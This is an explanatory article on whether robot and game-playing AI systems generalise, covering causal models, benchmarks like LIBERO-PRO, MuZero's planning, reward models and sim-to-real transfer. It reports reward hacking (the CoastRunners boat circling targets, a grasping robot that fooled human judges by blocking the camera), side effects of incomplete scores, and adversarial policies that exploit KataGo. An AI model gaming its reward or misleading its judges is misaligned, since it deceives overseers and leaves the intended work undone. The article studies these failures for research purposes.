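The theorem's conditions are demanding. The best choice must depend on how the environment behaves, which excludes trivial tasks. The agent must do well after interventions on all the relevant variables, including hidden ones. The theorem assumes that the agent is told which intervention has occurred, which strengthens the conclusion, because adapting to an unannounced change is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge. The most important restriction for robotics is that the agent's decision may affect the outcome only directly, not by changing the environment. This allows tasks such as diagnosing a patient from fixed symptoms but excludes pushing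 plates around a table, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such tasks.

LeCun could cite the theorem against the view that a robot can be fully robust without knowing what causes what. It gives less support to his views on how to build one. The agent's choices must contain the same information as a causal model, but its network needn't have a separate part that predicts the future, so a vision-language-action model could in principle meet this requirement. The theorem also doesn't show that any training method will succeed. If the training data fit two causal models equally well, as recordings of a single table arrangement might, no method can tell which is right without further assumptions. Every real robot copes with only some changes, so it may have learned only part of the causal model.

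### Games with small changes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether programs that play Atari games can cope with changes that make a game easier. The researchers altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In Frostbite, the ice floes stop drifting and line up. The programs had trained on 200 million frames of each original game and got no practice on the altered ones.

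All the standard deep learning programs did much worse on most of the changes. People trained on the original game for 10 to 15 minutes and were then tested on it for 15 minutes. They improved on 13 of 15 altered games, did slightly worse on another, and did clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, though still better than the programs.

In Pong, the computer opponent always moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so a program can infer where the ball is from the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, programs that relied on this shortcut missed easy shots. Earlier researchers had inspected which parts of the screen influenced a Pong program, but this did not reveal the shortcut, because both paddles and the ball had an influence and the program seemed to be playing sensibly.

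These results support the general expectation behind Lake and colleagues' prediction that DQN would collapse if someone recoloured its game. But the paper's title is too strong. One program, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, but its average across the wider set of variations stayed above the human expert level. Programs that received a list of objects instead of pixels handled new colours well, and one type lost only about 20% overall. All these programs had also started from random parameters and trained on a single unchanging game, so their training never penalised relying on the wrong paddle.

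Go programs train against much more varied play because self-play keeps producing new positions. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports training an opponent that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in over 97% of games. The opponent is bad at Go but wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer, and it also works against other superhuman programs that the opponent never trained against.

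Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained the program on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it against a succession of new attackers, and changed the network's design. Some versions resisted the known attacks, but new attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring-shaped pattern of stones.

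These experiments changed only the opponent's behaviour, not the rules of Go. They show that a program can be superhuman against almost everyone and still have a weakness that self-play never removed. It is less clear how much this matters for robots. An attacker searches for the worst case over a huge number of games, but a household robot faces no such search in a kitchen, so it could have many such weaknesses and rarely encounter one.

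The best counterexample from games is XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground that DeepMind built in 2021. It generates terrain, objects and goals automatically, and the final agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Without further training, they could make some progress at nearly every new test game that a person could play, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. A successor agent from 2023 improved at new tasks over a few attempts about as quickly as people do. Richens and Everitt list it among the agents that adapt widely even though nobody built causal reasoning into them. Their theorem suggests that such an agent has learned some causal knowledge anyway.

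XLand supports the optimists' claim that training on a wide range of tasks makes agents more robust. The layout and the goal changed so often that a shortcut tied to either would have failed. But the physics stayed the same, and the new games were built from the same stock of objects and rules as the training games.

### Robots and rearranged tables

Robotics researchers have run similar tests on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves bottles, bowls and other household objects. Policies usually train on 50 demonstrations per task, and the standard test changes the starting positions by amounts a person can hardly see. The best vision-language-action models succeed over 95% of the time on this test.

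In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that much of this was memorisation. When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where it had been. When they typed "xxx" instead of an instruction, the robot made nearly the same movements. One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do one and then the other.

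The table shows success rates (%) on LIBERO-PRO. A "new task" means a different goal in a familiar scene. π0 and π0.5 are models from Physical Intelligence, and OpenVLA is an older open model. *From Pixels to Actions–Towards Native Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) presents NEO-VLA and reports all the figures in the table.

| Model | Objects look different | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | New task |
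| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 93.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| NEO-VLA | 84.3 | 98.0 | 3.0 | 6.3 |

These models fail the last two tests, which a robot can't pass by repeating a memorised movement. It can pass the first two that way, because everything is still in the same place and the task is the same.

However, the zeros are partly due to how people ran the test. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) warn in *RageVLA* that scores on new tasks depend on which instruction the policy receives. π0.5 succeeds 26% of the time instead of 1% when it receives the instruction stored in the altered task file. *HarnessPAI* (2026) reports a score of about 51% for π0.5 on one of the four groups of tasks, both with objects swapped and with new tasks. These models are still fragile, but 0.8% is not a good measure of how well π0.5 understands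 a new request.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested milder changes in seven categories. The next table combines its results with NEO-VLA's. The third column shows OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, after extra training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations.

| Type of change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with varied data | NEO-VLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
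| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 72.6 |
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Wording of instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 91.7 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 96.9 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 96.6 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.2 |

On unchanged tasks, π0 scored 94%, OpenVLA-OFT 98% and NEO-VLA 97%. Compared with these scores, a new wall or a brighter lamp reduced the older models' success relatively little, while a different starting position for the arm eliminated most of it. The high scores for reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, it usually reached for the original one.

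NEO-VLA's column shows how much the field has improved in about a year, at least at handling changes in how a scene looks. Changes to the arm's starting pose may be nearly solved too, since *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that handles 96.2% of them. The same paper says that changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult.

Homes change in several ways at once, so robustness to one change at a time may not be enough. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) tested six models from identical starting positions, with each of six changes separately and then with all six together. With mild changes, one model failed only 13% of the combined tests, but three quarters of those failures came from starting positions where it had succeeded with each change separately. Some robots also succeeded with all six changes after failing with one. In the worst case, the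 combined result differed from what the separate tests implied for 34.5% of starting positions. Because unexpected failures and successes often cancelled out, the average success rate could completely hide these differences.

Newer benchmarks are moving closer to real housework. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tests long household tasks and compares each changed run with a matching unchanged one to find where the robot starts to go wrong. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) scores the ability to do new tasks separately from the ability to withstand disturbances. All of these tests take place in simulation, and trials in unfamiliar homes are harder.

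### Can training supply the interventions?

Proponents of scaling can reply that varied data already contains interventions. Engineers who randomise the position of a glass in a simulator carry out $do(\text{position})$ thousands of times. Robots that practise also choose their own actions, so they learn what those actions cause.

Singh and Kanjilal, who work at a robotics start-up, tested the first half of the reply. They cut LIBERO's human demonstrations into stages such as approaching and grasping. Then they moved and rotated the objects at random and carried the gripper's path along with them:

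$$\tilde{T}_{\text{gripper}} = \tilde{T}_{\text{object}}\; T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\; T_{\text{gripper}}$$

Each $T$ is a position and orientation, and the tilde marks the new scene. The formula keeps the gripper in the same place relative to the object. They replayed each new demonstration in the simulator and kept the roughly 130,000 that worked. Their policy, RageVLA, averages 55% on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and new tasks, where the models on the official leaderboard average 11% or less. It has 0.21 billion parameters, far fewer than most of its rivals. Nearly tripling the size of the part that chooses movements barely helped.

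RageVLA changes the policy's input as well as its training data, by adding a list of the objects and their positions. To check that the policy used this list, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions but left the camera images correct, and success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. *Grounded Action Model* (2026) also gives its policy the positions of the relevant objects, and the policy averages 61% success across LIBERO-PRO without rearranged demonstrations. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the policy the right variables. De Haan and colleagues' fix similarly needed the ball and the printed number to be separate variables.

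Varied data mostly helps with the kinds of change that developers thought to include. In Fei and colleagues' experiment, the extra demonstrations raised success with new camera viewpoints by 37 percentage points, but with new starting poses by only 9. RageVLA's developers didn't vary the colours or textures of objects, and it scored lowest when appearance changed. In a simulator, engineers can list the variables and randomise them all. Nobody has such a list for family kitchens, so developers who rely on real recordings have to hope that, across enough homes, the important variables will happen to vary independently.

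Pretraining may reduce how much of this work they have to do. *From Pixels to Actions–Towards Native Vision-Language-Action Policies* compared two ways of training NEO-VLA for a robot. The model succeeded in 69.4% of tests in randomised scenes when it continued to train on general questions about images and text alongside the robot data. When it trained on robot actions alone, its success rate fell to 10.7% and it lost the ability to produce valid text. Knowledge from the internet evidently helps a model ignore irrelevant changes, provided that later training doesn't erase it.

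The second half of the reply, about a robot's own actions, works for the brake light. A policy that waits for the light before braking will hit something and lose reward, so training will change it. It doesn't work for Pong, where the programs also learned entirely from their own actions but still wrongly relied on the opponent's paddle, because nothing they did separated its movement from the ball's. Practice breaks only coincidences that the learner's actions can disturb. For example, a robot can't find out what happens under different lighting by moving its arm.

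*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines pretraining with practice. It starts with a general language model that can interpret images and reason in words, and trains it to control a simulated arm by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The only reward was 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. The model's success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. Its success rate was 57.4% on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks in familiar scenes, and it later completed 60% of 30 trials on a real robot it had never trained on.

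Tang and colleagues compare the 57.4% with 0.75% for π0.5. The fairer comparison is with the 26% that π0.5 achieves when given the right instruction, and their model's success rate is still more than twice that. On the original tasks, though, π0.5 is more than 20 points better. The two models also differ in size, pretraining and how they choose movements, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the robustness came from practice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 80.6% on the original tasks in the same set-up without Tang and colleagues' training, which suggests that much of the robustness comes from general reasoning ability. A model that reasons about each move can read a new instruction and work out what to do, whereas training on 50 nearly identical demonstrations of each task does little to teach a policy to use the instruction.

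## Can a system plan for goals that nobody has scored?

Game programs plan using a score that someone has supplied. A robot acting on a new instruction has to predict the results of its actions and judge which result best fits the request.

### The planning rule

Value-conditioned planning scores a whole series of predicted states with one function, $U$. In practice, most planners look a limited number of steps ahead and estimate the rest. For a goal $g$, they choose the actions that maximise

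$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r_g(\hat{s}_k, a_k) + \gamma^H\, V_g(\hat{s}_H)\right]$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward for each predicted step, and $V_g$, the value function for that goal, estimates the reward still to come after the last predicted state, $\hat{s}_H$.

Suppose a robot has predicted the results of two ways to clear a table. Carrying all the plates in one stack would take one minute and make six loud clatters. Carrying them in pairs would take three minutes and make one. If the robot loses a point for each minute, the stack is better, scoring −1 against −3. If a baby is asleep and the robot also loses a point for each clatter, the pairs are better, scoring −4 against −7. The robot can use the same predictions for both goals.

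Changing $r_g$ is easy if somebody can write down the new reward. The value function $V_g$ is harder to replace, because a system normally learns it from experience of pursuing that goal. A planner could do without $V_g$ by predicting all the way to the end of the task, but it would then have to rely on its world model's predictions a long way ahead.

### One planning step in MuZero

MuZero, the DeepMind program that learns its own predictor, applies this rule without knowing the rules of its games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions:

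- The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value.

To choose a move, MuZero runs many simulations inside this model. At each step of a simulation, it picks the action with the highest

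$$Q + 1.25\, P\, \frac{\sqrt{\textstyle\sum N}}{1 + N}$$

$N$ is the number of times the search has already tried the action, $Q$ is its average result so far, and $P$ is the network's probability for it. (The factor 1.25 rises slightly in long searches.) The first term favours actions that have done well. The second favours actions that the network recommends but the search has barely tried. With invented numbers, a position with three possible moves might look like this after 16 simulations:

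| Move | $N$ | $Q$ | $P$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| B | 4 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

MuZero picks B, although A has the better average. It then chooses the same way from the hidden state after B, and continues until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. The dynamics function predicts the result of that action, and the prediction function gives the new state a value, say 0.80. MuZero uses this value to update every action on the path, so the average for B becomes (4 × 0.50 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.56. In a game that awards points along the way, it also adds the predicted points, which gives the same sum as the planning rule.

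MuZero runs 800 simulations before each move in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game. It then makes a real move, favouring the actions it simulated most often, observes the result and starts a new search.

In training, MuZero runs its model for five steps along actions it took. It compares the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities with the rewards it received and the results of its later searches. The hidden state does not have to describe the board. With this training, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules, unlike MuZero. In Go, MuZero's model worked as well as the true rules even when the program searched for ten seconds a move, about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari games, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

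### A model that is right about one score

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can work. A planner of this kind uses its model only to calculate expected rewards and values. A model is *value equivalent* to the world, for a set of policies and a set of value functions $v$, if both give the same answer to every such calculation:

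$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{world}}\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

Suppose a robot pushes a mug away from the edge of a table, and the mug ends up on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10%. If all that matters is that the mug doesn't fall, both places are worth 1. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts a value of 1. Then the family asks for the mug on the left. Left is now worth 1 and right 0, so the push is worth 0.9, but the model predicts 0.1.

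Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because a small network can't represent everything. In their experiments, small models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than equally small models trained to predict the next state. They also prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the planner must handle more policies and value functions. In a world with ten states, ten sufficiently different value functions leave only the true model, as long as the policies together cover every action in every state.

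A system that trains on many goals should therefore learn a model it can reuse for other goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which an agent's action values for a set of goals fit only one model of the world, and reports recovering accurate models from trained agents even with very few goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent needs an increasingly accurate world model as its performance improves or its goals get more complex. Neither result helps when a new goal depends on something, such as noise, that was irrelevant to all the earlier goals.

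New goals have also been harder for MuZero than new surroundings. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, first tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels. After 30 million frames of training, it beat earlier methods that had used 200 million. Planning helped, as did also training the model to predict more than rewards, values and actions. The same techniques helped less when the researchers trained MuZero on 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm and then tested it on tasks with new rewards.

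One possible remedy, described in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), is to learn how the world behaves separately from what anyone wants. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, did this by making the reward depend only on a set of symbols within the model's state. Their models adapted without further experience to new rewards that the same symbols could express. Someone still has to choose symbols that cover whatever a user might later care about.

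The training data can also undermine this remedy. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on new goals that require familiar states and actions in combinations that experts rarely produce. In one task, Push-T, the models' predictions responded too little to changes in the action in regions where the training data were one-sided. The models had apparently learned a shortcut, like the policy that relied on the brake light. A model that has learned what usually follows experts' actions may be wrong about what a different action would do.

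### Errors that grow, and a search that finds them

A planner uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors build up. Suppose the model adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and any existing error grows or shrinks by a factor of at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

With an error of 1 millimetre per step and 20 steps, this comes to about 5 millimetres if $L = 0.8$, 20 millimetres if $L = 1$ and 187 millimetres if $L = 1.2$. A marble settling into a bowl is like the first case, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, while a stack of plates beginning to tip is like the last. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured such errors on simulated and real systems and found that the system's own behaviour affected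 them more than the choice of data or how the model was trained.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found the same growth in MuZero, trained on three simple games. Its reward predictions were nearly perfect over short horizons but got worse with each extra step, even for its own way of playing. They were worse still for sequences of actions that it was unlikely to choose. The researchers then removed the network's probabilities, $P$, from the search, so that it explored all actions equally. Planning failed completely in two of the three games, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The test was harsh because they had also replaced the learned value estimates with long simulations of random play. Still, the result suggests that $P$ not only saves time but also keeps the search close to actions that the model predicts well.

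This protection depends on the goal staying the same. The best plan for a new goal is likely to include actions that the old policy rarely took, which are the ones the model predicts worst.

A planner also tends to choose plans that its model overrates, because it picks whichever plan looks best. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 plans that would each succeed half of the time, and its estimates of their success rates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to succeed 82% of the time, though its real success rate is still 50%. With only ten plans, the best-looking one would appear to succeed 65% of the time. Comparing more plans would make this robot more overconfident without improving its choice.

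*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several ways to reduce the problem and concludes that none eliminates it. For example, a planner can use several models and penalise plans on which they disagree, but the models may make the same mistake if they learned from the same data. The planner can also look fewer steps ahead, but then it has to rely more on $V_g$, which it doesn't yet have for a new goal.

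### Why household goals are hard to score

Even perfect predictions won't help if the score is wrong. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle through the same three targets instead of finishing the race, because this earned more points. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score without achieving what the designer wanted. It can be hard to choose a score that rewards the intended goal, even in a game with exact rules and automatic scoring.

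A kitchen gives a planner many more opportunities of this kind. Suppose a designer scores a table-clearing robot with a weighted sum of things it can measure:

$$U = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

The first version of the score penalises only dishes left on the table and time taken, so the best plan is to sweep everything onto the floor. The designer adds a penalty for breakages, and the robot stacks the wet plates on somebody's laptop. Anything the score leaves out has a weight of zero, so the planner will choose a plan that does any amount of damage to it if that saves a second. Such damage is called a *side effect*.

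Asking the family for a complete list wouldn't solve this, because they may never have put into words that the good glasses don't go in the dishwasher, or that nobody touches the half-finished jigsaw. A better planner can make these omissions more harmful because, as with the 1,000 plans, a wider search is more likely to find a plan that scores well for the wrong reason.

### Value functions for many goals

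A system can learn one value function that takes the goal as an input, $V(s, g)$, instead of a new one for each request. People don't have to score anything, because a program can treat a recording that ends with a cup on the shelf as a successful attempt to put it there, whatever the person was trying to do. The program can also treat each earlier state in the recording as a goal that was reached.

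Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared four methods that train a policy to reach a given goal with a planner called PLDM. PLDM uses LeCun's JEPA design, and LeCun is a co-author. From its predicted representations of the scene, it chooses the actions that minimise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert z_{\text{goal}} - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert$$

where $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the representation of the goal and each $\hat{z}$ is a predicted representation. After acting, it observes the new state and plans again. A sixth method, HILP, learns a representation in which distance corresponds to the number of steps between two states, and a policy that can move in any direction through it.

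All six methods learned to steer a dot around simple mazes from recordings that contained no rewards. When the recordings were plentiful and good, PLDM did worst, reaching its goal 80% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for the others. Then the researchers removed every recording in which the dot passed through the door between two rooms. HILP still succeeded every time, PLDM 34% of the time, and the four goal-reaching policies between 8% and 26%.

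PLDM's advantage appeared when the maze or the task changed. All the methods could solve a maze that stayed the same, but after training on as few as five layouts, PLDM could find its way through new ones while the others mostly failed. The researchers also reversed the sign of PLDM's cost, so that it moved away from a pursuer instead of towards a goal. Without further training, it escaped more effectively than HILP. The four goal-reaching policies couldn't attempt this task because they can only aim for a state.

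This supports LeCun's argument that a separate world model makes it easier to change goals. But planning made PLDM about 100 times slower than the other methods. Sobal and colleagues also tested only simple navigation, and they don't know whether the results carry over to physical robots. The new goal was the old one reversed. Distance to an image of a clear table would show whether the dishes were gone, but not how much noise is acceptable or what may go in the bin.

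### Learning the score from people

Developers can also learn a score from people's judgements. They show someone two attempts at a task, $A$ and $B$, and ask which is better. They then train a network, called a *reward model*, to give each attempt a score $R$ so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If the scores of two attempts differ by 2, for example, people should prefer the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. Nobody has to list every preference, because people can often recognise a bad result that they wouldn't have thought to rule out.

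However, the reward model can be wrong, and a system that maximises its score will find the mistakes. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera. The people judging it approved because it appeared to be holding the object.

Physical Intelligence uses a simpler kind of judgement to improve its robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that learns from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty for failing. A separate network uses the images and the instruction to estimate the total reward from each moment onward, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

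From these estimates, the developers calculate the *advantage* of what the robot did, meaning how much better it went than expected. Suppose the network expects a shirt to take another 100 steps. After 50 steps, it expects 30 more. The advantage is

$$-50 + (-30) - (-100) = 20$$

so the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. If the advantage is above a threshold for that task, the developers add the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input when they train it on those actions. Otherwise they add "Advantage: negative". The model therefore learns from its bad attempts without learning to repeat them. At run time, the robot always gets the positive label. When a person takes over to correct the robot, those actions count as positive too.

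On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Because the robots did real tasks on physical hardware, these results are much stronger evidence about housework than experiments with a dot in a maze.

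But π∗0.6 doesn't plan. It estimates how well its usual behaviour is going and has no model for predicting the results of new actions. Teaching it a new standard takes a lot of work. In one experiment, the developers counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, which the existing policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, that is up to 67 hours of robot time to learn one preference about one shirt. People also had to judge the results and reset the scene. The reward subtracts a point for each step, so it always favours speed, even when a baby is asleep and quiet matters more.

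### Language models as planners

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a 2022 system in which Google researchers used a language model's general knowledge to plan for a robot. The model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag". It could rule out using a placemat as a rag, but it depended on other software to move the robot.

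Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech (*HomeBody*, 2026) tried a similar division of labour with a much stronger model. They connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra first guided the robot around the room, choosing where to look, and built a simulated copy of the kitchen from the recordings. For each request, it then chose from a library of skills for navigating, picking, placing and opening drawers. If a skill failed, Astra received that result and could choose again. Neither Astra nor the skills had been trained on data from that kitchen.

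One request to Astra was to gather the coffee bags and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. Another came from a person who had forgotten their medicine, which was out of sight, so Astra used images from its exploration to work out which drawer to open. Nobody had written a reward for either request. Astra interpreted the words and used its general knowledge as the score.

Two demonstrations in one kitchen show that this can work, but they don't measure how often it does. They also don't show how Astra would weigh speed against noise, or what it would do with a carton only slightly past its date. Its plans are limited to what the skills can do, and the robot can be slow. One clip of it taking an object out of a drawer plays at up to 14 times normal speed.

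Astra can also control a robot without a skill library. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the company Toloka on a two-armed robot in 20 fixed scenes, each with three objects and two containers. The robot had to put a named object in the correct container. Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it chose the movements directly from camera images. A classical program, which finds the objects, builds a three-dimensional scene and calculates a path, succeeded 30% of the time. Astra had also written that program, in a couple of evenings, so the result is weak evidence of what experienced engineers could have built in several months. The program mostly failed on awkward shapes such as clamps, because someone has to anticipate each special case.

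With one attempt per scene, 90% means 18 successes out of 20. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, but the gap between the two methods is too wide to be luck. Each episode cost about $5, so putting away 20 items one at a time would cost $100. Toloka also had to adjust for Astra's slow responses. The goal in each scene was fully specified, so the test measured control but not judgement about what a person would want.

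Toloka got a worse result when Astra used text descriptions to pick from a list of predefined movements: it succeeded only 25% of the time, even on an easier test with one object and one container. HomeBody's skills are larger units that use cameras and can retry, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a language model's success as a planner evidently depends heavily on which actions it can choose from and what it observes.

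Anthropic had reached the same conclusion with older models. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported that language models directly controlling a simulated arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. The models did far better when they supervised a pretrained robot policy, although the combination usually did worse than the policy alone. The best models improved on the policy only for tasks it couldn't do by itself. Models steering a four-legged robot also had trouble remembering where things were and replanning around obstacles they couldn't see.

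Direct control has improved quickly since then, judging by Astra's 80.6% in Tang and colleagues' similar test. Williams reports that Astra also briefly led *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robot policies in simulation and on real hardware. But Astra still pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, which is too slow for most tasks. Zeyu Shen, a robotics researcher at Princeton, told Williams that it doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

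The clearest evidence that Astra can plan for a goal nobody has given it comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player also has to work out the aim. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and planned with them. These rules amount to a world model that Astra builds while playing, so it doesn't need a value function from earlier training on the game. But the game confirms a correct guess about the aim by moving on to the next level. In a kitchen, Astra would get no such feedback if it misjudged which carton had gone bad and threw out the wrong one.

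## When does success in simulation carry over to hardware?

A simulator gives a robot much of what a game gives a program, including exact restarts and almost unlimited practice. But the policy must then work on hardware, and every simulator is an approximation.

If $J$ is the average score of a policy $\pi$, its sim-to-real gap is

$$G(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this drop in performance from the differences between the simulator and the world that cause it. Nobody can remove all of those differences, but a policy that tolerates them can still work. Benchmarks such as LIBERO-PRO don't measure the gap between simulation and hardware, because both the original and the altered scenes run in a simulator.

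### Four kinds of mismatch

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of the gap by the parts of a reinforcement learning problem: observations, actions, transitions (how the world responds to an action) and rewards. A robot that puts glasses in a dish rack could face differences between simulation and reality in all four.

| Mismatch | In the simulator | On the real robot |
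| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | The depth camera measures the distance to every surface | The camera gets no reading from clear glass |
| Action | The gripper closes as soon as the policy commands it | The gripper closes a moment later, when the arm has moved on |
| Transition | The glass slides into a tight slot | The glass jams |
| Reward | The program counts a success once the glass is in the right place | The glass falls over when the gripper lets go |

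A success rate can't show which mismatch between simulation and hardware caused a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends sending the same commands to the real and the simulated robot. If the two move differently, the mismatch is in the motors or the physics. If they move alike but their camera images differ, the mismatch is in the observations.

Reinforcement learning can make a small mismatch between simulator and hardware worse, for the same reason that a planner tends to choose plans whose value its model overestimates. Training strengthens whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors. For example, if simulated objects can sink slightly into each other, a policy may learn a grip that works only because of this overlap. An easy check is to replay successful attempts with finer time steps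 or different contact settings and discard those that fail.

### Calibrating, randomising and correcting

*System identification* means adjusting the simulator until it reproduces measurements from the robot:

1. Send a series of commands to the real robot and record how it moves.
2. Send the same commands to the simulated robot, using initial guesses for masses, friction and motor strength.
3. Change the guesses until the two movements match.

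Engineers can also keep a range of plausible values instead of a single best guess. If $\xi$ stands for the unknown values and $\mathcal{D}$ for the recordings, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\xi \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \xi)\, p(\xi)$$

This takes robot time, and the movements must reveal the properties being estimated. A grasp that never slips gives little information about friction. A strong motor with a heavy load can move almost exactly like a weaker motor with a lighter one. No choice of $\xi$ will help if the simulator leaves something out, such as the damper that stops a drawer from slamming.

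Domain randomisation starts from the assumption that some values will stay unknown. Engineers choose a range for each one, and the simulator draws new values for each practice attempt. Training then looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ with the best average score over all the draws:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[\, J(\pi_\theta;\, \xi) \,\right]$$

This needs no robot during training, but it takes more computation and someone has to choose the ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real robot, while ranges that are too wide make the policy overcautious, because it has to use movements that work on both slippery and sticky surfaces. Training with moderate variation can work better than training on an exact copy. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which policies trained on a set of loosely similar versions of a scene succeeded 90% of the time in the real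 one, compared with 25% for policies trained on a single faithful copy.

The third remedy is fine-tuning on real data. Engineers can train the policy further on real attempts, or use a few real attempts to correct the simulator and continue training in simulation. The second option needs less robot time, but the correction is reliable only in situations like those the robot encountered. The first real attempts could also damage the robot, because the policy hasn't yet been tested on hardware. Engineers need fresh trials to check the result, because they can't judge a simulator's fit from the data they used to fit it.

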